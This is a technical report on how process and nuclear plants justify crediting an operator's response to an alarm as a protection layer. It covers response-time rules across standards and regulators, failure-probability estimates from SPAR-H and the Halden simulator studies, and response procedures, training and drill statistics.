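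These results show that an alarm can have a sensible set point and a large margin to the design limit and still leave an operator too little time to respond. They come from one column at the design stage and depend on the model and the failures the engineers chose, so they do not establish how often guessed times are wrong across the industry. Simulation needs a detailed model, so a plant may reasonably save it for alarms where the formula gives a short time or where the rate is likely to change.

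### Minimum times in process plants

Bridges and colleagues want an operator to have more than 5 minutes to respond entirely from the control room, and more than 10 if the response involves work out in the plant. Both figures come from their own firm's database. They do not accept expert judgement alone as support for a PFD of 0.1 if the operator has less than 15 minutes for the whole response, if the operator has no explicit instructions, if several people must cooperate, or if nothing confirms that the action has worked. In any of these cases, the company has to calculate the operator's reliability or collect data from drills.

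The 5-minute minimum is hard to meet using estimated times alone. After the 5-minute decision allowance, a 6-minute window leaves one minute to notice the alarm and act. A company that wants credit for such a quick response will usually have to time its operators doing it.

Company procedures typically require that the operator have at least 10 to 15 minutes to act from the control room, according to The Petro Solutions, and field action can need considerably longer. The CCPS books of 2001 and 2015 both accept human response as a protection layer and set criteria for it, and the later book includes datasheets for qualifying it. Much of Bridges and colleagues' validation method was in the draft of the 2015 book, but CCPS cut it before publication, so the method rests on the authority of experienced consultants rather than CCPS.

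The American Petroleum Institute's standard API 2350 covers overfill prevention for petroleum storage tanks. Process Worldwide's *Reducing the risk of overfills* describes response time in the fifth edition as the time it takes to detect a high level, trigger an alarm and stop filling. An owner who has not calculated this time for a tank must use a default. Inspenet, a trade publication, lists the defaults as 60 minutes for a Category 0 tank, 45 for Category 1, 30 for Category 2 and 15 for Category 3.

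Tanks in the higher categories have more reliable level gauges, so their alarms may sit closer to the top, according to APG's *Response Time To Tank Level Alarms*. On the example tank, the defaults put the alarm 600 mm below overflow in Category 0 and only 150 mm below in Category 3. According to Emerson's *API 2350 standard for overfill prevention*, owners either work out their own response time or accept conservative alarm levels that reduce usable capacity. Both companies sell level instruments and benefit when owners upgrade, but the arithmetic is sound.

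IEC 61511 itself mentions an hour, in a different context. Part 3 includes the risk graph, a method for choosing a SIL from four factors: how many people the accident could hurt, how often they are present, whether they could avoid the hazard, and how often the demand arises. In the example in the British Standards Institution's *BS IEC 61511-3* (2003), a team may treat the hazard as avoidable only if something alerts the operator that the safety instrumented system has failed, there are independent means to shut down the plant or for everyone to escape, and the time between the alert and the accident exceeds one hour or is "definitely sufficient" for the necessary actions. A team can therefore accept less than an hour, but it has to show why that is enough.

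### Nuclear time rules

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects automatic systems to deal with fast faults, and no operator action to be necessary for about 30 minutes. In its guidance for inspectors, *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), ONR acknowledges that this figure does not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need. The premise is that operators are most likely to make mistakes just after an accident begins, when they are under stress, face many alarms and do not yet understand what is happening. Designers have to build this time into the equipment, for example by providing enough cooling water to last until operators have had time to think.

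ONR starts the clock when the control room shows the operator that a safety system is needed. The operator has 30 minutes to detect, diagnose and plan, or longer if the analysis shows that these take longer. Only then may the safety case count the action itself:

$$\max(30,\; t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}}) + t_{\text{act}} \;<\; T_{\text{available}}$$

All times are in minutes. T_available ends at the last moment when the safety system can start and still bring the plant to a safe state. The example tank fails this test even with its motorised valve, because 30 plus 3 exceeds 30. To pass, its alarm would have to be more than 330 mm below the overflow level.

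For actions out in the plant, ONR wants at least 30 minutes for diagnosis in the control room, followed by time for communication, travel and the action itself. The International Atomic Energy Agency guide that ONR quotes suggests 30 minutes for control-room actions and 60 for actions out in the plant. ONR has not adopted the 60-minute figure and warns that 60 minutes may not be enough.

Under the rule, operators can still start a safety system early or try to restore one that has failed during the half hour, but they should not be able to disable one that is working correctly while the plant still needs it. ONR also accepts shorter times for simple cases, such as a crane driver stopping the crane in response to an alarm. The driver is already engaged in the task, the possible faults are few and clear, and the right action is always to stop.

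#### Time available against time required

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets no amount of time beyond which it accepts an operator action without review. Under NRC's *Guidance for Evaluating Credited Manual Operator Actions* (2016), a company must show that the time available exceeds the time required and justify the margin. The company estimates the time available by analysing how the plant behaves, and the time required by analysing each step of the operators' work, including reading the procedure, talking to colleagues and travelling.

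One acceptable margin is the longest time it would take to recover from any single credible mistake. In the example of the tank's hand valve, the operator needs 19 of the 30 minutes available, so the response fails the half rule. If the worst single credible mistake is closing the wrong valve first, and correcting it takes another 8 minutes, the operator still finishes in 27. The response could then meet this criterion, but the company would have to justify the 8-minute estimate.

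The NRC reviews actions more closely when the margin is less than 30 minutes, and expects the company to have its time estimates checked with at least two methods by people who did not make them. Real crews then perform the actions on a full simulator. Their average time must not exceed the estimate, and each crew's time plus the margin must be less than the time available. If the crews cannot meet these limits, the NRC expects the company to change the design strategy and consider automation. The NRC's fire guidance likewise asks for timed demonstrations in which people carry out the actions as far as possible.

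Two cases in NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) show why the regulator is so insistent. At the Salem Unit 2 reactor in New Jersey, operators had to switch the emergency cooling pumps to a new water source as a storage tank emptied, which took more than ten manual actions. In 1996 the company adopted a new procedure that assumed 11.3 minutes for the switch after a small leak. The company lacked adequate evidence for the worst case, in which a valve fails to close automatically. Its simulator could not reproduce that failure, its trials with crews left out the extra steps the failure would require, and its analysis did not account for credible mistakes.

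At Prairie Island in Minnesota, the emergency water intake could not have supplied the required flow after an earthquake if the river was low. The company planned for operators to cut off cooling water to less important equipment. It assumed they would have at least an hour to do this because a canal would stay available that long, although the canal was not designed to survive an earthquake. The NRC took enforcement action. Unlike at Salem, where the company had too little evidence for how fast its people could work, the problem at Prairie Island was the company's assumption about how much time they would have.

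Companies can start from an American nuclear standard, ANSI/ANS-58.8, which gives reasonable response times for operator actions. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission cautions that those times were validated on analogue controls, so they may not fit digital control rooms. GlobalSpec, a standards database, lists a 2019 edition that includes methods for calculating, validating and tracking the times.

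### Why the figures differ

| Who sets it | Where it applies | Minimum time | What the time measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges and colleagues | Response from the control room | Over 5 minutes | Maximum allowable response time |
| Bridges and colleagues | Response in the field | Over 10 minutes | Maximum allowable response time |
| CCPS books | Human response as a layer | Criteria in datasheets | Whether the person can act in time |
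| Companies, according to The Petro Solutions | Response from the control room | 10–15 minutes | Alarm to completed action |
| EEMUA (2007), according to Akintoye and Harrow | Alarms credited as layers | 20–30 minutes | Time for the operator's response |
| API 2350, according to Inspenet | Petroleum tanks, Categories 0 to 3 | 60, 45, 30 and 15 minutes | Assumed time to stop filling |
| IEC 61511-3 risk graph | Action after the safety instrumented system has failed | Over 1 hour, or definitely sufficient | Alert to accident |
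| ONR | Nuclear safety systems | About 30 minutes | Indication to first credited action |
| International Atomic Energy Agency | Nuclear reactors | 30 minutes in the control room, 60 in the field | Delay before analysts credit an action |
| NRC | Credited nuclear operator actions | No fixed time; closer review if the margin is under 30 minutes | Time available minus time required |

Much of the spread arises because the figures measure different things. Bridges and colleagues set a minimum time for a single response that operators have a guide for. The API defaults apply when nobody has calculated the response time, so they err on the long side, and an owner with good evidence may use less. ONR's 30-minute rule sets how long equipment must manage alone. The risk-graph hour applies to an operator who has just learned that the automatic protection has failed, which is a worse position than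 answering an early alarm with that protection still in reserve.

API 2350 and the half rule also account for margin differently. On the example tank, an owner who has documented a 19-minute response could, on response time alone, set the alarm 190 mm below overflow under API 2350, while the half rule requires 380 mm. Before comparing two companies' response times, an engineer needs to know whether either figure already includes a reserve.

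Complexity explains some of the remaining difference. A reactor can fail in many ways that look alike at first. ONR accepts that a 30-minute period may have limited value in a simpler facility with few possible faults, but the licensee has to make that argument. A chemical plant with one alarm, one cause and one valve is more like the crane than the reactor, but a complex unit where several faults produce the same alarm is more like the reactor.

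Regulators differ on when the operator's time starts. WENRA, the association of western European nuclear regulators, counts from the initiating event, while ONR counts from the indication to the operator. In 2008, a reviewer of an early NRC draft wrote in the margin, "Less than 30 minutes from what?", asking whether the period ran from the event or from its detection.

Suppose the example tank's automatic shut-off fails when the level is 500 mm below overflow. The alarm sounds 20 minutes after the failure, and the tank overflows at 50 minutes. If an analyst counts the 30 minutes before action from the failure, they may credit an action that starts at 30 minutes and ends at 33, although the operator has had only 10 minutes since the alarm. If they count from the alarm, the action starts at 50 minutes and ends at 53, too late to prevent the overflow.

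## Where the one-in-ten failure probability comes from

An operator with enough time can still miss an alarm, misread it or close the wrong valve. A LOPA team can take the usual PFD of 0.1 for this layer from a table. Much of the support for that figure comes from estimates that American researchers made for nuclear control rooms in the early 1980s. Since then, researchers have also counted the failures of real crews in simulators.

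### The published values

The British Standards Institution text of Part 3 (2003) lists 0.1 as the typical PFD for operator response to alarms, the same as for a control loop. The CCPS books of 2001 and 2015 also use 0.1 as the ordinary value for a human response. Consultants have published other figures. *Saved by the Bell* (2009), from the functional-safety consultancy exida, uses 0.2 in its worked example and tabulates values for different conditions. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection* (2013), a conference paper, recommends at least 0.5 for alarm systems in poor order. In *LOPA and Human Reliability* (2011), Bridges and Clark estimate the lowest PFD a well-run site can expect.

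| Source | Situation | PFD |
|---|---|---|
| British Standards Institution | Operator response to alarms | 0.1 |
| British Standards Institution | Trained person, no stress | 0.01 to 0.0001 |
| British Standards Institution | Person under stress | 0.5 to 1.0 |
| CCPS books | Ordinary human response | 0.1 |
| exida, worked example | Response to loss of cooling water | 0.2 |
| exida, table | Clear signs, trained operator, over 20 minutes, process always watched | 0.1 |
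| exida, table | The same, with a response drilled until it is automatic | 0.01 |
| exida, table | Conditions not met | 1.0 |
| *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection* | Site has not reviewed its alarms or shown that the alarm system performs acceptably | At least 0.5 |
| Bridges and Clark | Every human factor at its best | 0.05, normally rounded up to 0.1 |

The 2003 annex does not derive its figures or explain how the three entries for people fit together. An alarm that warns of a fire or a burst vessel is likely to put the operator under stress, yet the annex gives the operator's response a PFD of 0.1, far lower than the 0.5 to 1.0 it gives a stressed person. The figures could be consistent if 0.1 is an average over many alarms. With failure rates of 1% when calm and 50% under stress, the average would be 0.1 if operators were stressed during about 18% of alarms, and about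 0.26 if they were stressed during half. exida notes that safety-critical alarms are most likely to sound during major upsets, so the higher share is plausible for the alarms that a LOPA credits.

exida also points to a review of the 100 largest plant losses, in which operator failure was the second most common cause after mechanical fatigue of equipment. That supports caution in general, but it can't produce a PFD, because a list of accidents leaves out all the alarms that operators answered correctly.

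For the batch reactor in the first section, a PFD of 0.2 instead of 0.1 raises the frequency of a fire after loss of cooling water from 10⁻⁷ to 2 × 10⁻⁷ a year. A PFD of 0.5 raises it to 5 × 10⁻⁷. The plant would meet an illustrative target of 3 × 10⁻⁷ with a PFD of 0.2 but not with 0.5.

The estimate from Bridges and Clark is the most persuasive, because both work for a consultancy that defends crediting operators. If a site achieves 0.05 under the best conditions, one ordinary weakness that doubles the error rate brings it to 0.1 and leaves no margin. In 2026, Bridges and colleagues put the limit a little higher. They expect a failure rate of one in ten "or a little better" for diagnosing and responding to a critical alarm when human factors are under excellent control. On their account, 0.1 is close to the best a plant can do, although LOPA tables present it as typical.

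### Sensor, screen, person and valve

The equipment uses up part of the 0.1. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection* calculates the PFD of the sensor, logic, operator display and final valve together. It comes to 0.045 with an ordinary control system and 0.024 with hardware built for safety instrumented systems. Combined with the operator's own PFD, either figure gives

$$\mathrm{PFD}_{\text{layer}} = 1 - (1 - \mathrm{PFD}_{\text{equipment}})(1 - \mathrm{PFD}_{\text{operator}})$$

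To keep the layer's PFD at 0.1, the operator can fail no more than about one time in 17 with the ordinary hardware and one time in 13 with the better hardware. This is a tighter limit than the earlier one in 11, which left out the operator display. Neither alarm layer could reach a PFD of 0.01 even if the operator never failed. exida's value of 0.01 for a drilled response must therefore apply to the operator alone, and exida adds that plants rarely achieve it.

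### Diagnosis error against time

Much of the operator's share of the failure probability goes back to the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, which Swain and Guttmann (1980) wrote at Sandia Laboratories with NRC funding. They first issued their estimates as a draft for interim use, and the final edition followed in 1983. Its diagnosis curves show how the probability that control-room staff have not yet found the cause falls over time.

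Industry papers quote the handbook for a 90% chance of a correct diagnosis within 10 minutes. Bridges and colleagues also cite the 1983 edition for a 99% chance within 40 minutes. The first figure matches the handbook's nominal curve for a single abnormal event, but that curve reaches 99% after only 20 minutes. The handbook also has a more pessimistic screening curve, which analysts use to decide which tasks need closer study.

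| Minutes for diagnosis | Nominal curve, chance of failure | Screening curve, chance of failure | As quoted by Bridges and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.1 | – |
| 30 | 0.001 | 0.01 | – |
| 40 | – | – | 0.01 |

The misquotation errs on the safe side, since it credits the operator with less than the nominal curve does. A more serious problem is that 10 minutes of diagnosis gives a failure probability of 0.1 for the diagnosis alone, with nothing left for the equipment or for a slip while turning the valve. From 10 to 30 minutes, the nominal curve follows a simple rule:

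$$p = 10^{-T/10}$$

where T is the time for diagnosis in minutes. To keep the operator's share below one in 17, T has to be at least 12.4 minutes. A line through the two points that Bridges and colleagues quote, drawn on logarithmic scales, gives about 14 minutes, and the screening curve gives about 22. The 10-minute decision allowance in the previous section is shorter than all of these. It is still reasonable for an alarm with one likely cause and a written guide, since the operator then has little to diagnose. Where several faults can trigger the same alarm, the curves are a good reason to want more time.

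### SPAR-H and its multipliers

In 2005 the NRC published SPAR-H, a worksheet method that simplifies the handbook's approach. The analyst starts with an error probability of 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. The action figure comes from simple tasks such as pressing a button or turning a dial. The analyst then multiplies both by a number for each of eight performance shaping factors, the conditions that make errors more or less likely: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, the design of the controls, fitness for duty, and how well the organisation runs the work.

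Boring and Blackman, of Idaho National Laboratory, examined where the numbers in SPAR-H came from. Most of its multipliers have levels for normal, degraded and severely degraded conditions, which makes SPAR-H easier to apply than the 1983 handbook. But most of the multipliers trace back to that handbook, so agreement between the two is not independent evidence that either is right.

For an alarm with every factor normal, SPAR-H gives a failure probability of 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.011. High stress doubles this to 0.022. If the operator is also tired enough to count as degraded, a further factor of 5 brings it to 0.11. Stress and fatigue therefore take a trained operator with a good procedure and adequate time from failing about once in 90 alarms to about once in 9, which exceeds 0.1 even without including equipment failures.

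### A worked probability

Bridges and colleagues adapt SPAR-H for process plants. They add factors for the working environment and for communication, change some of the multipliers, and start from one error rate instead of two. They set it at 0.0008, which they call the lowest possible. They describe it as a rate per year, although it can only work in their calculation as a probability per response. The analyst corrects it for how often each operator practises, counting both drills and real alarms. With n practices a year, the practice factor is

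$$\mathrm{PF} = \left(\frac{250}{n}\right)^{0.6} + 0.4\left(\frac{n}{1000}\right)^{2}$$

and the operator's PFD is

$$\mathrm{PFD}_{\text{operator}} = 0.0008 \times \mathrm{PF} \times m_1 \times m_2 \times \dots$$

where each m is the multiplier for one human factor.

An operator who practises once a year has a practice factor of 27.5, which gives an error probability of 0.022. High stress doubles this to 0.044. Bridges and colleagues follow the SPAR-H report in expecting high rather than extreme stress when a person responds before an emergency has developed. Slight fatigue doubles the probability again to 0.088. They count anyone whose working day is longer than eight hours as slightly fatigued, and they regard this as normal in the process industry. Adding only 0.02 for equipment failure brings the layer's PFD to about 0.11, just above the 0.1 needed for the credit. With the 0.045 calculated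 for an ordinary control system instead, the PFD is 0.13.

The next table changes one condition at a time from this starting case and uses the 0.045.

| Condition | Operator's PFD | PFD of the whole layer | Within 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One practice a year, high stress, slight fatigue | 0.088 | 0.13 | No |
| The same, but the operator is rested | 0.044 | 0.09 | Yes |
| Practice four times a year | 0.038 | 0.08 | Yes |
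| Practice once in two years | 0.13 | 0.17 | No |
| Over twice the expected time, and more than 20 minutes | 0.044 | 0.09 | Yes |
| Barely enough time | 0.88 | 0.88 | No |
| Two people must cooperate, with no rules for radio calls | 0.53 | 0.55 | No |

More practice, more time and shorter shifts each bring the layer within the limit, so a site can choose the cheapest. The method doubles the error rate because the task needs more than one person, and triples it because the site has no standard for spoken communication. Bridges and colleagues consider the lack of such a standard normal for the industry.

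Procedures matter even more. Bridges and colleagues give a multiplier of 20 when the written procedure is missing from the workplace or no more than 75% accurate, and they also call this level normal for the process industry. Applied to the starting case, it gives 1.76, which can't be a probability. SPAR-H avoids such results with a correction for cases with three or more poor factors:

$$p = \frac{p_0 F}{p_0 (F - 1) + 1}$$

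Here p₀ is the uncorrected error rate and F is the product of the multipliers. With p₀ = 0.022 and F = 2 × 2 × 20 = 80, the result is 0.64, so operators at a plant with ordinary procedures, ordinary shifts and a yearly drill would fail to respond correctly about two times in three. Bridges and colleagues don't credit an operator without a troubleshooting guide, so they would never calculate this case for a credited alarm, but it illustrates how much the 0.1 depends on the quality of that guide.

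#### How far to trust the formula

The method is proprietary. Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy now part of Trinity Consultants, holds the copyright, and its staff wrote the paper. They based the multipliers partly on SPAR-H and partly on internal data. They give the practice formula without the data behind it, so a reader can check the arithmetic but not the exponent of 0.6, which sets how quickly skill fades. For the same starting case, an exponent of 0.5 would give 0.051 and an exponent of 0.7 would give 0.15.

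The formula can also give an error rate below the one the paper calls the lowest possible, because the practice factor is 0.76 at 500 practices a year. This does not affect LOPA credits, since no operator practises a safety alarm that often, but it suggests that the formula is a curve fitted for convenience rather than a description of how skill develops.

The method has two further problems. If the calculated PFD is above 0.1, the site gets no credit at all, whereas the reasoning in IEC 61511 would allow a smaller credit, such as a factor of 7 for a PFD of 0.13. Many alarms also skip the calculation, because Bridges and colleagues accept 0.1 on expert judgement alone if the response meets their conditions on time, instructions, teamwork and feedback. The starting case in the table can meet all four conditions, yet its calculated PFD is above 0.1.

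Dow Chemical developed a similar tool. Stack and Delanoy's *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* describes how a safety team lists the response activities, estimates the time needed and available, and assigns performance shaping factors. The tool then calculates a PFD for the whole layer, including the person and the other parts. It is meant to test whether one credit of 0.1 is justified, and Stack and Delanoy put two credits beyond its scope. Bridges and colleagues object that Dow's method cannot correct for poor human factors. That seems inconsistent with the performance shaping factors, which have their own weights in the calculation.

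Both tools take about 15 minutes per alarm. Bridges and colleagues admit that testing an operator's response directly takes about as long, and that drills are therefore probably the better choice.

### Crews in a simulator

The most direct evidence on how often trained people fail comes from simulators. For NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014), researchers put 14 licensed crews through two kinds of accident on a full simulator of a pressurised-water reactor at the Halden reactor project in Norway. In one, a tube broke inside a steam generator, the vessel where reactor water heats a separate water circuit to make steam. In the other, the plant lost the feedwater that carries away the reactor's heat. Each accident had an ordinary version and a harder one with extra faults or misleading readings. The researchers defined failure in advance, usually as missing a time limit.

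| Task | Ordinary version: crews that failed | Harder version: crews that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Find and isolate the leaking steam generator | 1 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Cool the reactor quickly | 1 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Reduce the reactor's pressure | 1 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Take a routine later step with no time limit | 0 of 14 | – |
| Isolate a relief valve that does not close, within five minutes | – | 0 of 7 |
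| Notice that a relief valve is leaking after closing it, within five minutes | – | 7 of 7 |
| Start emergency cooling before the steam generators run dry | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Start emergency cooling before the reactor core suffers damage | – | 0 of 7 |

In total, crews failed 3 of 66 ordinary tasks (about 5%) and 23 of 73 harder ones (about 32%). For the whole alarm layer to reach a failure probability of 0.1 with ordinary equipment, the operator can fail at most one time in 17, or about 6%. Crews met that limit on the ordinary tasks but not on the harder ones, where their failure rate corresponds to a risk reduction factor of about 3.

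The researchers made some tasks hard on purpose so that they could observe failures, so the 32% rate is not an estimate for real emergencies. The same crews appear in several rows, so the trials are not fully independent. The samples are also small enough that, if the true failure probability were 0.1, there would still be a 23% chance of seeing no failures among 14 crews. The researchers left out one operator who would normally be there, but each crew still had several people who could catch each other's mistakes, whereas a chemical plant may have only one person at the console.

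#### When the readings mislead

Both relief-valve tasks had a five-minute limit. No crew failed the task in which the valve did not close, because they trained on this procedure twice a year and always checked the isolation valve before using the relief valve. When the valve leaked after they had closed it, every crew failed. They had no reason to look beyond its position indicator, and the procedure led them on to other steps. The difference came from the information the crews had, so more practice at closing valves would not have helped.

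The feedwater accident could mislead crews in a similar way. The procedure tells crews to start emergency cooling when the water in two of the three steam generators falls below 12%. In the harder version, two of the three level readings were wrong and never went that low. Crews were also busy trying to restore a different water supply, and the researchers had made restoring it impossible. Only one of the ten crews recognised that the readings were wrong and started cooling in time. Two others started it in time because the reactor pressure rose high enough to meet another criterion, in one case after the crew had failed to reduce pressure as the procedure required. Crews trained for this accident only once every six years.

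These failures resemble an operator trusting a stuck flow transmitter. A LOPA that credits a low-flow alarm assumes that the alarm and the other instruments work correctly. The ordinary tasks support a PFD of about 0.1 for a clear, trained response to such an alarm, but not where the accident can also make the operator's readings wrong. The harder tasks suggest that such a case deserves little or no credit. An alarm flood can similarly hide a true reading.

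Time helped crews recover from being misled. All seven that missed the deadline for the dry steam generators started emergency cooling later, before the core would have suffered damage. They had 25 more minutes, during which the level readings stayed flat at different values and the fault became easier to see. Most of the analysts had assumed that one failure makes the next more likely, so they predicted a higher failure rate than the crews had. The result slightly strengthens the case for a second alarm to the same operator, as long as it brings new information and leaves time to use it, but does not justify multiplying two credits of ten.

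#### Testing the prediction methods

The Halden researchers also tested the methods analysts use to estimate such failures. Thirteen teams predicted the crews' error rates with a range of methods, and two used SPAR-H. All the teams made their predictions without knowing the results, and the people who analysed the crews' performance had not seen the predictions.

Different methods gave very different probabilities for the same task, even though the researchers had described each scenario in detail. For the hardest tasks, several analyses predicted much lower failure rates than the crews' actual rates. Some of these analyses left out diagnosis, and others identified the right difficulties but did not account for them in the probability. Many analyses ranked the tasks in the wrong order. No method was consistently conservative, and the NRC concluded that regulators should not assume any one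 of them is safe to use for screening.

Since nearly every method had only one team, the study could not separate the effect of the method from that of the team. The researchers planned a follow-up on an American training simulator with several teams for each method.

For LOPA, the results weaken any claim that a calculated PFD of, say, 0.06 proves that the credit is justified. A calculation can still show which factor is weakest, as in the table above, and this may be its main use. The NRC acknowledges that many older methods lacked a strong basis in data and that the uncertainties are sometimes large enough to affect its decisions.

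#### Newer data

Regulators and research institutes have since tried to replace expert estimates with counts of errors. The NRC's SACADA database and the Korean HuREX programme both collect records from nuclear operators' simulator sessions. The NRC has also published a newer method, IDHEAS-ECA, with the human error data that analysts need to calculate a probability. The method models how a person can fail to notice, understand, decide or act, and adjusts the probability for the conditions.

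Better nuclear data would make the operator's share of the PFD more certain, but the data would still come from licensed crews with detailed emergency procedures. American regulations require nuclear operators to be tested on abnormal procedures every year, and according to Bridges and colleagues such testing is uncommon in the chemical industry. If less practised operators fail more often, as the practice formula assumes, the 5% from the ordinary Halden tasks is probably too low for a chemical plant. A site has to test its operators to find out their actual failure rate.

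## Procedures, training and drills that keep the credit valid

A site can't measure how often its operators fail until it has written down what a correct response is. Before anyone counts an alarm in a LOPA, engineers and operators record its cause, consequence, corrective action, time to respond, priority and set point (exida lists these items as the documented basis of an alarm). At Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, this justification goes on a worksheet, which a team from engineering and operations approves. Under the principles in HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*, every alarm should have a defined response, whether or not it is credited. If a team can't identify a corrective action, the alarm is only a status message, and training can't make it a protection layer.

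### A response sheet for one alarm

According to exida's *Alarm Response Procedures More Than Just a Good Idea*, ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 require a response procedure that the operator can reach easily. Bridges and colleagues call it a troubleshooting guide, because nobody can predict the exact state of the plant when the alarm sounds. Their guide has four parts: the immediate action, a check that the alarm is real, finding and fixing the cause, and fixing or bypassing the problem. Much of the content can come from the hazard study. For example, if the study lists an open bypass valve as a possible cause, the guide tells the operator to make sure the bypass is tightly closed.

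Nuclear plants have used such sheets for decades. Florida Power Corporation's *PSA H Annunciator Response* (1989), for the Crystal River reactor, has columns for the condition, the other control-room readings that confirm it, any automatic action, the operator's action if the alarm is valid, and the sensor's set point and location. In the same series, *ESAB-A Annunciator Response* covers an alarm that sounds when cooling flow to the control-rod drives stays below 140 gallons a minute for more than five seconds. Two other alarms on the cooling pumps can confirm it. If the alarm is valid, the operator makes sure the standby pump is running, changes to the spare filter if the pressure drop across the first is high, and checks the flow path.

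The next table is an invented sheet for the batch reactor's low-flow alarm. It uses the four parts from Bridges and colleagues and adds the consequence and a time limit.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Alarm | Low cooling-water flow to the condenser |
| If nobody acts | Pressure rises, the plastic column bursts and the vapour may ignite |
| Time limit | Steam off within 10 minutes of the alarm |
| Act now | Close the hand valve in the steam line. Check that the steam flow falls to zero |
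| Is it real? | Compare the condenser's outlet temperature and the vessel pressure. If either is rising, the alarm is real |
| Find the cause | Check the water pump, the strainer and the valves in the water line |
| Fix or bypass | Start the standby pump. Keep the steam off until the water flow has been normal for 10 minutes |

Whether the credit is valid depends on which valve the operator uses. The temperature loop already uses the steam control valve and the automatic shut-off uses the block valve, so an operator response that relied on either would share a part with another credited layer.

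The sheet puts the action before the check because closing the steam valve only delays the batch. On a large continuous unit, a needless shutdown is expensive, and Bridges and colleagues see the ability to recognise a false alarm as one of the main reasons to use a person. A site that wants the check first has to fit it into the time limit. The check also has to use a different sensor, because rereading a stuck flow meter would not reveal the fault.

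*Best Practices for Writing Operating Procedures and TS Guides* (2017) describes how REC Silicon, a maker of silicon and silane gas, wrote about 36 of these guides for its plant at Moses Lake in Washington State, starting with the most dangerous processes. Production engineers set the safe limits, the hazard-study team described the consequences, and certified operators helped write the steps. The company then trained and tested its operators on the guides.

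### Training everyone who might be on duty

Bridges and colleagues want initial training for every operator on every shift, including the stand-ins who cover illness, holidays and training days. In *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations*, Bridges (2017) describes a sequence in which operators read the guide, do classroom or simulator practice, then discuss why the action matters and what choices they may face, and look at the tools they need. Operators often have no time to look anything up in a real event, so Bridges wants enough practice to make the response second nature. The written guide is then mainly for training and for finding the cause once the immediate danger has passed.

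Some obstacles become apparent only when someone tries to operate the valve. Bridges and Clark report that certain valves take several operators more than an hour to close, even with a wrench. Logerot notes in *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?* that when a control-room operator has to radio a colleague in the field, the response also depends on that colleague getting it right. For the pair to succeed 90% of the time, each of them has to succeed about 95% of the time.

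### The drill study

Bridges and Clark report one of the few published attempts to measure alarm response at chemical plants. Three companies took part, testing operators at a small batch plant in Texas, a specialty chemical plant in Alberta, and an ammonia plant and a urea plant in Malaysia. A supervisor or engineer handed a randomly chosen operator an index card with the name of a critical alarm and the time allowed. The operator went out and performed the response while the supervisor timed it. The operator failed if the response was wrong or too slow to prevent the accident. The tests took place on all shifts, mostly with little warning, and each took 10 to 15 minutes.

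| Site | Alarm | Tests | Average minutes | Limit in minutes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | High temperature in generator | 6 | 2.3 | 10 | 0 |
| Texas | Loss of acid flow to generator | 12 | 2.2 | 10 | 0 |
| Alberta | Low seal-gas pressure to bearings | 5 | 5.7 | 15 | 0 |
| Alberta | High compressor oil temperature | 5 | 6.3 | 30 | 0 |
| Alberta | Low level in steam drum | 5 | 4.9 | 15 | 0 |
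| Alberta | Very high compressor oil temperature | 5 | 6.1 | 30 | 0 |
| Malaysia | High level in ammonia absorber | 10 | 5.1 | 15 | 0 |
| Malaysia | Low temperature at ammonia compressor outlet | 10 | 4.9 | 15 | 0 |
| Malaysia | Low level in carbon dioxide compressor drum | 10 | 7.0 | 15 | 0 |
| Malaysia | High level in carbamate condenser | 10 | 6.1 | 15 | 0 |
| Malaysia | High pressure in carbamate condenser | 10 | 5.0 | 15 | 0 |
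| Malaysia | High pressure at steam controller | 10 | 5.4 | 15 | 0 |

All 98 responses were correct and in time. The slowest average response took 7 minutes, less than the 10 minutes Bridges and colleagues allow for the decision alone in a complex unit, so their desk estimates are probably cautious for a familiar alarm. Staff resisted the first tests but came to like them, partly because observers also learned what to do.

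The drills measured only what operators did after learning of an alarm. A card replaced the sensor, the alarm display and the act of noticing, so an operator who would have missed the alarm among others could still pass. The card also named the alarm, which left little to diagnose, and no operator faced a vessel that might burst. The short notice added some surprise, but an operator who is handed a card by a supervisor knows it is a test. Staff at the sites suggested adding stress and surprise in a carefully controlled way, and using simulators to test detection and diagnosis as well.

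### How many tests support a PFD of 0.1

Bridges and Clark's table gives an average PFD of 0 for every alarm, but a short run of successes can't establish that. If the true failure probability is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that the results leave open, at 95% confidence, is the one for which that chance has dropped to 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

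| Tests without a failure | Where this occurs in the study | Highest failure rate still compatible |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Each Alberta alarm | 45% |
| 6 | Texas, high temperature | 39% |
| 10 | Each Malaysian alarm | 26% |
| 12 | Texas, loss of acid flow | 22% |
| 29 | None; the minimum that supports 10% | 9.8% |
| 60 | All Malaysian tests together | 4.9% |
| 98 | All tests together | 3.0% |

These are upper limits, and the real rates are probably well below them. But operators who fail one time in five would pass all five tests about a third of the time, so five tests can't distinguish a PFD of 0.1 from one of 0.2. None of the twelve alarms has been tested enough to support a PFD of 0.1 from its own data.

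The figure of 29 tests applies only if there are no failures. With one failure a site needs 46 tests, and with two it needs 61. The equipment takes up part of the 0.1, so the operator may fail only about one time in 17, and showing that takes 50 tests without a failure. A unit with 20 operators who each do one drill per alarm per year would have 40 results for each alarm after two years and 60 after three, which is slow but feasible.

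### Pooling operators and alarms

Bridges and Clark argue for combining results across operators and alarms. The three sites saw the same outcome when one operator handled different alarms and when different operators handled the same alarm, so testing perhaps 5% to 10% of the operator–alarm pairs might be enough. Bridges answers the objection that people differ by arguing that every site at some point judges an operator competent to work alone, and that operators who reach that point can probably respond within 90% of one another's skill. Bridges gives no data for the 90%.

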